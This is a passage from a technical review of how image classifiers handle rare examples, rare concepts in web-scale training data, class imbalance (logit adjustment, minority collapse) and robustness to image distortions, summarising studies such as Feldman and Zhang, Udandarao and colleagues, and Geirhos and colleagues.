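Measuring the memorisation score directly would require retraining a network many times without each image in turn, which means millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated the scores with far fewer training runs. They trained each network on a random 70% of the images, so every image was in the training set for about 70% of the networks and missing for the rest. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on an image estimates its score, and the same networks provide estimates for every image. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes.

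On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Training without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6. Feldman and Zhang suggest that removing random images did less harm because most of them are easy and add nothing. But the difference is small for so many images, and accuracy fell only slightly in both cases. The memorised set also includes outliers and mislabelled images, which contribute almost nothing according to the theory.

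The theory also predicts that if a memorised image is the only training example from its subpopulation, removing it will hurt accuracy on test images from that subpopulation and almost nowhere else. Feldman and Zhang used the same networks to look for pairs of training and test images linked in this way. They kept pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and its presence in the training set raised the chance of labelling the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

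| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images in the pairs | Test images that depend on only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

They then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000, and trained again. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 linked test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, and this drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost overall. The removed images had helped with those test images and had almost no effect on the rest. This strongly supports the mechanism in Feldman's theory, because a general loss of training data would have lowered accuracy across the whole test set.

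Some of the effect comes from how people assembled the image collections. When one training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. Over 80% of the links between training and test images were weaker, and these mostly joined different photographs that looked alike. In Feldman's ten-class example with perfect coupling, seeing one member of a subpopulation raises accuracy on the others by 90 points. Real networks come close to this only for near-duplicates, either because coupling is weaker in practice or because the networks could already partly recognise the other images.

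The experiment also leaves most test errors unexplained. With the full CIFAR-100 training set, the networks got about 2,390 of the 10,000 test images wrong, and only about 250 of these errors were on the 888 linked images. Many of the others could be images from subpopulations with no training examples, as the theory would predict, but they could equally be images that resemble another class too closely. A search for influential training images can't distinguish these causes, because errors of either kind can occur without one.

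A high memorisation score does not distinguish an unusual image from a mislabelled one. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise current research for confusing the two. Their survey describes tests by Carlini and colleagues for telling valid rare examples from outliers. For instance, separately trained networks agree more about the valid examples. If such tests are reliable, a learner could memorise the valid rare examples without memorising the outliers. Feldman argues that a learner must fit both, but his argument assumes that nothing in the images shows which singletons are useful.

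### Irrelevant details and separate clusters

An accurate learner may need to store much of the content of its training examples, which takes far more than the few bits needed for a label. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) studied tasks where this is necessary. In one of them, each example is a string of bits and each class is a cluster of strings that share the same bits at a few fixed positions, with the rest random. After seeing one string from a cluster, the learner doesn't know which positions are fixed, so to recognise another member it has to compare the new string with the whole of the old one, including the random bits.

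Brown and colleagues prove that in such tasks every learner close to the lowest achievable error produces a model containing on the order of nd bits about its n training examples, each d bits long, which is a constant fraction of the training set. This holds even for an observer who already knows the true clusters, so the stored information is about the particular examples. With enough examples of each cluster, a far smaller model would be accurate enough. They also reconstructed singletons by attacking simple classifiers trained on artificial data of this kind.

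A network whose training data include only one photograph of a bird from below has a similar problem, because one example doesn't show whether the outline or the clouds will recur. But the network can learn from photographs of other birds that clouds don't matter. The proofs rule out this kind of help by assuming that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for images. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption.

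Feldman's theorem gives a lower bound on error, but it does not guarantee that a learner able to memorise will do well. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) provides such a guarantee for a simple case, in which two equally common classes consist of bell-shaped clusters along a line. The positive class has one cluster, at μ. The negative class has a common cluster at −μ, containing a share p of its examples, and a rare one at 3μ. The positive cluster lies between the two negative ones, so a linear classifier, which can draw only one boundary, can't separate the classes. Its error stays near or above (1 − p)/2, which is 5% when p = 0.9, however far apart the clusters are.

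By comparison, a classifier that models the rare cluster separately can bring its error close to zero if the clusters are far enough apart and there is enough data. The difference between the two classifiers shrinks as the rare cluster becomes smaller. The better classifier is given in advance the fact that the negative class has two clusters, along with the size and spread of each. The result shows why a classifier needs to be able to treat a rare group separately, but does not explain how a network could identify that group without being given this information.

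### Subtypes with no training images

In Feldman's numerical examples, a learner does no better than chance on a subpopulation it has never seen. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) measured how well networks perform on unseen subpopulations. They trained networks from scratch to recognise broad categories, such as dogs or fungi, and kept every image of certain subtypes out of training. They then tested whether the networks could name the broad category of images from those subtypes. The held-out subtypes have zero frequency in the training distribution, so the test images are out-of-distribution, whereas Feldman's training and test images come from the same distribution.

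These results are for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, except on CIFAR-100, where the network is the smaller ResNet-18. Confidence is the probability the network assigns to its own answer. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are tasks from BREEDS, a benchmark built from ImageNet. ImageNet-25 groups ImageNet's classes into 25 categories. iNaturalist consists of photographs of plants, animals and other organisms, grouped here by biological order.

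| Dataset | Training subtypes per category | Accuracy, seen subtypes | Accuracy, unseen subtypes | Confidence, seen subtypes | Confidence, unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 84.7% | 44.8% | 90.9% | 78.5% |
| ImageNet-25 | about 15 on average | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| Living-17 | 2 | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Nonliving-26 | 2 | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% |
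| iNaturalist | about 137 on average | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |

Across all five network designs, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-25 and the BREEDS tasks, and by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist. Unseen subtypes are clearly harder, as the theory requires. But accuracy on them remained between 30% and 70%, compared with 4% to 6% for guessing. A network can apparently learn most of what it needs to recognise an unfamiliar breed of dog by training on other breeds.

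This affects the size of Feldman's estimate more than its logic. His general theorem allows a learner to infer some labels from other examples, and only the worked figures assume random guessing. If we replaced random guessing with ResNet-50's 39% error rate on unseen ImageNet-25 subtypes, the avoidable error in the Zipf example would be about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.39, or 3 percentage points, instead of 7. The lowest achievable error would fall from 15% to about 7%. These figures are only illustrative, because people defined the held-out subtypes, which may be much broader than the subpopulations in the theory.

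The networks' confidence fell much less than their accuracy, by only 2 to 16 points. An ideal learner in Feldman's model would have low confidence on an unseen subpopulation, where it can only guess, but these networks mostly didn't. Su and colleagues also distorted images of seen subtypes, using noise and blur among other methods, until accuracy fell by as much as it had on unseen subtypes. These distortions lowered ResNet-50's confidence by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for the unseen subtypes. Rescaling the confidence values using images of seen subtypes reduced this overconfidence but never removed it.

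In ImageNet-25, the networks were more overconfident on unseen subtypes in categories with fewer training subtypes (rank correlation −0.82). Other differences between categories could have caused this, so Su and colleagues also varied the number of subtypes directly while keeping the number of images per category fixed. Going from one subtype to four reduced the gap in calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, from 31 points to 23.

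### What makes an image rare for a network

Feldman writes that subpopulations are "artifacts of the representation used by the learning algorithm". A representation here is the list of numbers a network computes from an image before choosing a class. Two photographs belong to the same subpopulation if the network represents them similarly, whether or not a person would see the resemblance. The theory takes these groups as given and calculates what follows from their frequencies. It does not derive the groups from the images and the network, so we can't use it to predict whether a bird seen from below will be a rare kind of image or an ordinary bird image.

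In Feldman's model the subpopulations exist before training starts, but in a deep network, training on an unusual image helps determine which other images it resembles. Feldman and Zhang showed how much this matters when they trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, kept its representation fixed and retrained only the last layer on random 70% subsets. Only 38 training images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed representation had already placed the unusual images near others of their class, so the last layer had little left to memorise.

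Su and colleagues found a similar dependence on the network when they tested whether distance from the training images in its representation could identify unseen subtypes. For networks trained from scratch on broad categories, distance scored 0.45 on ImageNet-25, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The score rose to 0.75 for a network first trained on ImageNet's 1,000 narrower classes, even though that earlier training had not included the held-out subtypes. Yet accuracy on unseen subtypes fell by about the same amount in both cases, so distance in the representation is at best an incomplete measure of the rarity that causes errors.

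However, which images count as rare depends only partly on the network. Feldman and Zhang compared four convolutional designs on CIFAR-100 and found that they memorised largely the same images, and that where they differed, the differences closely tracked accuracy. The agreement must come from something about the images and the rest of the training set. The comparison did not include vision transformers or networks trained on other collections, so it can't show how far the agreement extends.

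Explaining a network's error by calling the image rare can easily become circular. The memorisation score picks out images that networks get wrong when those images are missing from training, so it can't also explain why networks get them wrong. An independent explanation needs a measure of rarity that can be calculated before training. One such measure, the number of training subtypes, predicted overconfidence fairly well across categories, but Su and colleagues found that it could not reliably identify which individual category would fail.

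## Rare concepts in web-scale training data

A whole category can also be rare in a training set, and Li and colleagues treat this imbalance between classes separately from unusual examples within a class. Rare categories are easier to study in one respect, because anyone with access to the training data can count a category's images before training starts rather than inferring its rarity from the network's errors.

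Such counts are especially useful for CLIP. Developers call its results "zero-shot" when it classifies images without further training on the test categories. But the hundreds of millions of web images used to train such a model may already include most of those categories.

### Counting concepts in captions and images

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests. Most were class names, such as "tench" or "goldfish", and the rest were nouns from captions and from prompts for image generators. They then searched for these concepts in five public training sets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs.

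A concept's frequency was the number of image-caption pairs in which both the image and the caption matched the concept. A caption matched if it contained every word of the concept's name. An image matched if RAM++, a network that tags pictures from a list of descriptions, tagged it with the concept.

The team compared these frequencies with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. The CLIP models took 17 classification tests and two retrieval tests, in which a model has to find the caption that belongs to an image or the image that belongs to a caption. In all three kinds of task, average performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency. For classification, the relation is

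accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(frequency)

Here a is the accuracy at a frequency of 1, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in frequency. Suppose a and b are both 10 percentage points. A concept with 10 matching pairs then has an accuracy of 20%, one with 100 has 30%, and one with 1,000 has 40%. Reaching 90% would take 100 million pairs.

The measured averages follow this pattern only approximately. These are for CLIP models with the same medium-sized vision transformer, ViT-B/16, trained on four different datasets:

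| Training set | 0 matching pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

Between the 1–10 and 1,000–10,000 columns, accuracy rises on average by 6 to 10 points per tenfold increase in matching pairs, depending on the training set. But the model trained on LAION-400M did better on concepts with 1 to 10 matching pairs (52%) than the model trained on CC-3M did on concepts with 1,000 to 10,000 (39%). A concept's frequency alone is therefore not enough to predict how accurately a model classifies it. Images of other concepts apparently help too, as Su and colleagues found for unseen subtypes.

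The "exponential data" in the title refers to a comparison between concepts within one training set. We can't use this comparison to predict the effect of growing the whole set tenfold, because that would increase every concept's frequency and probably raise a as well.

For LAION-400M, models did as well on concepts with no matching pairs as on those with 1 to 10. Some concepts in the zero column may really be absent from the dataset and recognisable from related ones. But the search also missed some images, because Udandarao and colleagues set a strict threshold for RAM++ to avoid false matches, accepting that it would exclude some true ones.

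They offer no theory of why the relation is logarithmic. Each concept may have its own long tail. Suppose the pictures of a concept fall into 50,000 kinds, with the same frequencies as in Feldman's Zipf example. After 50 training images, about 23% of new pictures belong to a kind the model has already seen. The share rises to 43% after 500 images, 63% after 5,000 and 83% after 50,000, so each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points. A logarithmic relation can therefore arise without any defect in the learning method, but nobody has shown that this explains CLIP's results.

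### The Let It Wag! test

Udandarao and colleagues then built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The median concept had about 98 matching pairs. The test has 130,000 images, spread evenly over the concepts. The team searched for images posted after January 2023 to reduce overlap with existing training sets. They also checked the labels by hand.

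All 40 CLIP models in the comparison scored lower on the rare concepts in Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. The paper's summary gives the gap as up to 20 percentage points, but in the full results it ranged from 11.5 to 36.8 points and exceeded 20 for 26 of the models. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on Let It Wag!. The model with the smallest gap, which was larger and trained on more carefully filtered data, scored 83.4% and 71.9%. Among the high-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.58 extra points on Let It Wag!, so the gap tended to be smaller for the stronger models.

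### Frequency or something that goes with it

Near-copies of test images in the training set cannot fully explain why models do better on frequent concepts. Udandarao and colleagues tested this explanation on a version of LAION containing 200 million pairs, from which they removed the 50 million images most similar to ImageNet's test images. A model trained on the rest was substantially less accurate, but the logarithmic relation between concept frequency and accuracy remained.

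The relation also held for a model trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts, so it is probably not specific to web data. It held across different wordings of the class names given to CLIP and different training objectives, and when the team counted matches only in captions or only in images.

None of these controls changes the frequency of one concept while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would be to train the same model several times, with 10, 100 and 1,000 images of the tropical kingbird. Comparing existing datasets is a poor substitute, because the same concepts tend to be rare in all of them. The correlations between their concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97.

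The most obvious rival explanation is that rare concepts are often fine-grained. Let It Wag! includes many bird species, snakes, dog breeds and aircraft models. Telling a Cassin's finch from other small birds would be hard for a model even with plenty of photographs. ImageNet also contains many dog breeds, but it has a larger share of easily distinguished objects. Udandarao and colleagues did not match rare and common concepts for this difficulty, so the gap between Let It Wag! and ImageNet probably overstates the effect of rarity alone.

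Accuracy depends on more than frequency. For the two smallest datasets, accuracy dipped among the most common concepts. The team suggests that some of these have ambiguous names, such as "watch" and "bear", while others cover too wide a range of images.

Poor captions could also contribute. The image and caption had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset. If someone posts a photograph of a Cassin's finch with the caption "visitor at the feeder", CLIP learns little about the species' name from it. The pair also adds nothing to the matched frequency, which therefore partly measures caption quality.

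*BioCAP* (2025) gives some evidence that better captions can partly make up for a shortage of photographs. BioCAP is a CLIP-style model for biology, trained with machine-written captions that describe what organisms look like. It did better than CLIP and an earlier biological model, BioCLIP, and the improvement was largest for the 5% of species with the fewest training images. CLIP was also trained on different images, so the comparison with CLIP does not isolate the effect of captions.

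### What unequal classes do to a classifier

Experiments on ordinary classifiers can isolate the effect of frequency better, because the experimenter can make a class rare by removing some of its images. These classifiers have a list of output weights, wₖ, for each class k. They compute a representation h of the image, and the score for class k is the product wₖ · h. The scores, also called logits, are then converted into probabilities pₖ. With the usual loss function, one step of gradient descent changes the weights of class k in proportion to

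(sum over images of class k of (1 − pₖ)h) − (sum over all other images of pₖh)

The first sum pulls the weights towards the representations of the class's own images, and the second pushes them away from those of other images. Suppose a training set has 5,000 cats and 50 lynxes. At the start, the network gives each class a probability of about 0.5, so the pulls on the lynx weights total 50 × 0.5 = 25 and the pushes total 5,000 × 0.5 = 2,500. The pushes weaken as the network learns to assign lower probabilities to "lynx". Training settles when the two sums balance, which leaves "lynx" with a low score on images that could show either animal.

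Rare classes can also end up with smaller output weights, depending on the training method. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Rare classes had smaller weights than common ones under gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, but similar or larger weights under Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The two methods gave comparable error when every class counted equally, so small weights can't be the general cause of failure on rare classes.

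In extreme cases, the output weights of different rare classes become identical. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted this effect, which they call minority collapse, in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. They used a simplified network in which a freely chosen representation for each training image replaces everything below the last layer. They limited the average squared size of the representations and of the output weights, then worked out which representations and weights gave the lowest training loss.

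When all classes are the same size, the best solution spaces the output weights as far apart as possible. When one group of classes is large and another is small, the weights of the small classes move closer together as the ratio of large to small class size increases. Above a finite ratio, they become identical. Intuitively, separating the small classes uses part of the limited weight budget but barely lowers the average loss. Classes with the same weights get the same score on every image, so the network cannot distinguish them even on its own training set.

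Fang and colleagues then tested for the effect in a real convolutional network. They kept seven CIFAR-10 classes at 5,000 images each and progressively shrank the other three. The weights of the small classes merged at close to the predicted ratio, which is impressive because the theory predicted the effect before anyone had observed it. However, the prediction applies to networks trained for a long time with a limit or penalty on the size of their weights. Many rare classes also fail at ratios too low for their weights to merge completely.

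Far more often, the decision boundary moves towards the rare class. Menon and colleagues illustrated this with two bell-shaped clusters of points in a plane, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the first cluster supplied only 5% of the data. If both classes counted equally, the best boundary would be the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, halfway between the clusters. If the clusters have a standard deviation of 1, the boundary that minimises average error over all the data is x₁ + x₂ = 1.47, much closer to the rare cluster. This shift raises error on the rare class from 8% to 35% and lowers error on the common class from 8% to below 1%.

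The shift still lowers total error from about 8% to 2.4%, so a classifier can fail on a rare class even when training works perfectly.

### Adjusting the scores or retraining the final layer

One obvious remedy, giving images of rare classes more weight in the loss, often has little effect on a large network. Menon and colleagues explain that this is because a solution with zero training loss remains optimal whatever weight each image has.

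Logit adjustment changes the scores directly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given image x is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y), where P(y) is the share of images that belong to class y. Dividing by P(y) removes the advantage that a common class gets merely from being common. On the logarithmic scale of the scores, division becomes subtraction, so the adjusted classifier predicts the class with the largest value of

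score of y − τ · ln(πᵧ)

Here πᵧ is the class's share of the training images, and τ controls the size of the adjustment. With τ = 1, a class with 5 training images gains ln(100), or about 4.6, relative to a class with 500. In the two-cluster example, this moves the boundary back to the halfway line. A developer can apply the formula to a trained network or build the same correction into the loss during training.

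The usual measure of success is balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of the individual classes. Menon and colleagues compared logit adjustment with an earlier method that divides each class's final-layer weights by a power of their length:

| Dataset, with unequal classes | Ordinary training | Rescaled final-layer weights | Logit adjustment after training | Logit adjustment during training |
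|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 21.5% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.6% | 58.8% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet | 53.1% | 49.4% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist | 38.7% | 34.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

The rescaling column uses the best setting found for each dataset, while the logit-adjustment columns use τ = 1 throughout.

Another way to find where the failure on rare classes arises is to retrain only the final layer. In a 2019 experiment, researchers trained a whole network normally on classes with unequal numbers of images. They then kept its representation fixed and adjusted only the classifier on top, for example by retraining it on batches in which every class appeared equally often. On long-tailed versions of ImageNet and iNaturalist, this outperformed specially designed losses and more complicated networks. The representation must therefore have contained information about rare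 classes that the original final layer did not use.

But all these methods leave most of the error. On the unequal version of CIFAR-100, logit adjustment lowered balanced error by at most 5.5 points, from 61.6% to 56.1%. Part of the remaining error comes from the smaller training set, which has about 11,000 images instead of 50,000, rather than from imbalance. But accuracy also remains much lower on rare classes than on common ones. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined logit adjustment with a method that pastes objects from rare classes onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was 62.4% on the most common group of classes and 26.1% on the rarest. Also showing rare classes more often raised accuracy on the rarest group to 31.4%, but lowered it to 48.7% on the most common group and reduced overall accuracy.

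Logit adjustment corrects for how often a class occurs, but it adds no information about what the class looks like. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that the formula assumes that images of each class have the same distribution in training and testing. Even when this assumption holds, the network's estimate of P(x | y) is poor because five photographs of a species can't show all its poses, ages and backgrounds. The formula also can't undo minority collapse, because two classes with identical weights and equal numbers of images receive the same correction and their scores remain tied. Retraining the final layer could separate them only if their representations still differ.

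These results may not carry over to CLIP, which works from class names and so has no separate output weights that could shrink or merge. Its text network could still represent the names of two rare birds with similar vectors, but the experiments on ordinary classifiers do not test this. Logit adjustment would also require knowing how often each concept appears in the training data, which is often private.

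### Rare species in recent models

Newer vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, still have trouble with fine distinctions. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested them with a collection of 1.86 million questions about 217,000 images. The models handled broad biological categories well but failed on fine-grained tasks. Larger models improved mostly on the broad categories, where performance was already good. This is less encouraging than the Let It Wag! results, where stronger models narrowed the gap, although the two tests use different models and tasks.

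A model may fail to name a species because its representation doesn't distinguish the species, or because it can't connect a good representation to the right name. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) proposes separating these causes with two tests. A simple classifier trained on the representation measures how much information about the species it contains, and the model's own answers show how much of that information the model can use. More photographs might be needed if the representation is poor, while better captions might be enough if only the link to the name is missing.

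Some specialised classifiers still fail almost completely on rare animals. *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (2026) studied photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in North America. On a new test set designed to reduce the biases of the original collection, accuracy fell to about 0% for two small classes, horse (63 images) and wild turkey (148 images). The classifiers tended to label these animals as more common species. The new photographs also looked very different from the training images, and some turkeys were only partly visible. The failure therefore involves both rarity and distribution shift, and moving the decision boundary could at best correct for the rarity.

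## Training on one distortion and testing on another

More photographs of a rare species are hard to get, but a program can add noise to any photograph, so an experimenter can train a network on as many noisy images of common objects as it needs. If networks fail on noisy images only because they have never seen any, this training should fix the problem, and the benefit might extend to other distortions. In a 2018 experiment, training on one distortion worked very well for that distortion but hardly helped with others.

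### People and networks on twelve distortions

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) first compared people with three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. They grouped ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, because most people would call a German shepherd a dog. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and then clicked on a category. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. Five or six people took part in most of the experiments, which produced 82,880 responses in total.

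Four of the twelve distortions involve spatial frequency, or how rapidly brightness or colour varies across an image. A clear sky contains mostly low frequencies, while fur and fine print contain high ones. A low-pass filter blurs the image by removing high frequencies, and a high-pass filter removes low ones, leaving mainly edges and fine detail. Phase noise shifts the wave patterns that make up an image, and power equalisation gives every image the same mix of frequencies. The other eight distortions are greyscale, false colours, low contrast, rotation, uniform noise (a random amount added to each pixel) and three settings of a program that scrambles local detail.

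People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and false-colour images. People did better on all the other distortions, slightly for low contrast, phase noise and power equalisation, and by a larger margin for the rest. As the distortions grew stronger, the networks also assigned more of the images to a few categories. ResNet-152 labelled almost every image with strong uniform noise as "bottle", whereas people still spread their answers fairly evenly across the categories.

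### Training on the distortions themselves

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new ResNet-50 networks from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet. Each network in the table below was trained on only one kind of image, with distortion strengths ranging from none to severe. The tests used an intermediate distortion strength. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among networks trained on one of the other distortions, including greyscale.

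| Test distortion | People | Trained on colour photographs | Trained on the test distortion | Trained on one other distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% | 6.0–10.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | not tested | 6.1% | 79.4% | 5.8–7.9% |
| Low contrast | 47.6% | 13.1% | 89.4% | 10.2–39.8% |
| Low-pass filter | 49.8% | 21.1% | 92.6% | 8.3–29.9% |
| High-pass filter | 48.5% | 18.9% | 78.4% | 6.6–16.4% |
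| Phase noise | 57.4% | 23.3% | 81.4% | 7.4–46.6% |
| Rotation by 90° | 78.5% | 36.5% | 89.0% | 8.0–43.3% |

Every specialised network beat people on the distortion it was trained on. The comparison favours the networks, because they had trained on huge numbers of images with that distortion and the people had not. But the result shows that the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the objects, and that a network with an ordinary design and training procedure could learn to use it.

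Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to a person. Yet the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored only 10.2% on uniform noise, and the one trained on uniform noise scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, which is no better than guessing. The network trained on uniform noise also scored only 8.1% on ordinary colour photographs, so it had not learned a general way to recognise objects despite noise.

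Mixing ordinary photographs into the training set let a network recognise both photographs and the noise it was trained on, but not a new kind of noise. A network trained on half colour photographs and half uniform-noise images scored 97.9% on the photographs and 84.6% on uniform noise, but only 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on every kind of image in the experiment except one. These networks did well on all eight kinds they had seen, so a single network can handle many distortions. But on the kind left out, they scored only 11.0% when it was uniform noise and 13.6% when it was salt-and-pepper noise.

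### ImageNet-C and its error measure

Comparing methods for making networks more robust requires a common set of distortions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 distortions to ImageNet's validation photographs. The distortions include three kinds of noise, four of blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital changes such as pixelation. Each has five levels of severity, giving 75 versions of the test. CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10.

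Some distortions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network's errors with those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The corruption error of network f on distortion c is

CE(f, c) = (sum of f's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 distortions. Suppose there were only two:

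| | Error without distortion | Error on noise, severities 1–5 | Sum | Error on fog, severities 1–5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network f | 20% | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70% | 250 | 25, 30, 35, 40, 45% | 175 |
| AlexNet | 40% | 65, 75, 80, 85, 95% | 400 | 42, 46, 50, 54, 58% | 250 |

The corruption errors are 250/400 = 62.5% for noise and 175/250 = 70% for fog, so the mCE is 66.25%. The mCE is relative to AlexNet's errors and is not an error rate.

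A network can get a low mCE by being more accurate on all images. The relative mCE corrects for this by first subtracting each network's error on undistorted images. In the example, f's relative error is (250 − 100)/(400 − 200) = 75% for noise and (175 − 100)/(250 − 200) = 150% for fog. The average is 112.5%, so by this measure f loses more accuracy to distortion than AlexNet does, even though it makes fewer mistakes. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, but most of its advantage over AlexNet came from better accuracy on clean images (23.9% error, against 43.5%), and its relative robustness was about the same as AlexNet's.

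ImageNet-C's guidelines discouraged researchers from training on its 15 distortions but allowed training on others, such as uniform noise. Uniform noise is very similar to the benchmark's Gaussian noise, whose random amounts follow a bell curve, so researchers can follow the guidelines and still train a model on something close to the test. Li and colleagues point out that ImageNet-C has also lost its value as an out-of-distribution test for models trained on web-scale data.

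### Noise training that does help with other distortions

Results on ImageNet-C soon challenged the conclusion that noise training helps only with the noise used. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained a pretrained ResNet-50 further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images. With a well-chosen noise strength, this beat almost every earlier method on ImageNet-C. They improved the results further with adversarial noise training, in which a second network learns to generate the noise that causes the classifier to make the most errors. The improvement extended to distortions other than noise.

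Rusak and colleagues note that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. In half of the salt-and-pepper training images, each pixel had at least a 50% chance of turning black or white. For uniform noise, Geirhos and colleagues reduced the images to 30% contrast before adding the noise. In the test, this noise had a standard deviation of about 0.20 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That is as strong relative to the faded image as a standard deviation of about 0.67 would be at full contrast, ignoring pixels pushed beyond the ends of the scale.

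Strength is therefore a plausible reason for the different results, but the experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether training began from scratch. Salt-and-pepper noise may also be a special case. *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs* (2023) found that Gaussian, speckle and Poisson noise had largely interchangeable effects in training, but models trained on other kinds of noise were not robust enough to salt-and-pepper noise.

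### The spatial-frequency explanation

Milder noise can still make a network worse at some distortions. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10-C after several kinds of training. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over the five severities:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment | All distortions except the one tested |
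|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 78.3% | 93.4% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 60.0% | 85.6% | 90.2% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 90.6% | 92.3% | 95.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% | 90.2% |

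Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, from 54% to 83%. But it lowered accuracy on fog by 18 percentage points and on contrast changes by 25.

To explain this pattern, Yin and colleagues subtracted each original image from its distorted version and used the Fourier transform to measure the spatial frequencies in the difference. The transform expresses an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own frequency and direction. Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, but photographs contain mostly low frequencies, so the noise is stronger relative to the image at high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies. On this account, a network trained with noise learns to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones, which helps against noise but makes fog and contrast changes more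 damaging.

They tested the explanation by adding one wave pattern at a time to images, always at the same strength. The ordinarily trained network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on noise made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest. When they added noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained one.

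A more direct test was to put a low-pass filter in front of the network, so that it had to rely on low frequencies. As predicted, accuracy rose on noisy and blurred images and fell on images with fog or altered contrast. The network was not trained on noisy images, so familiarity with noise cannot explain the gain on them.

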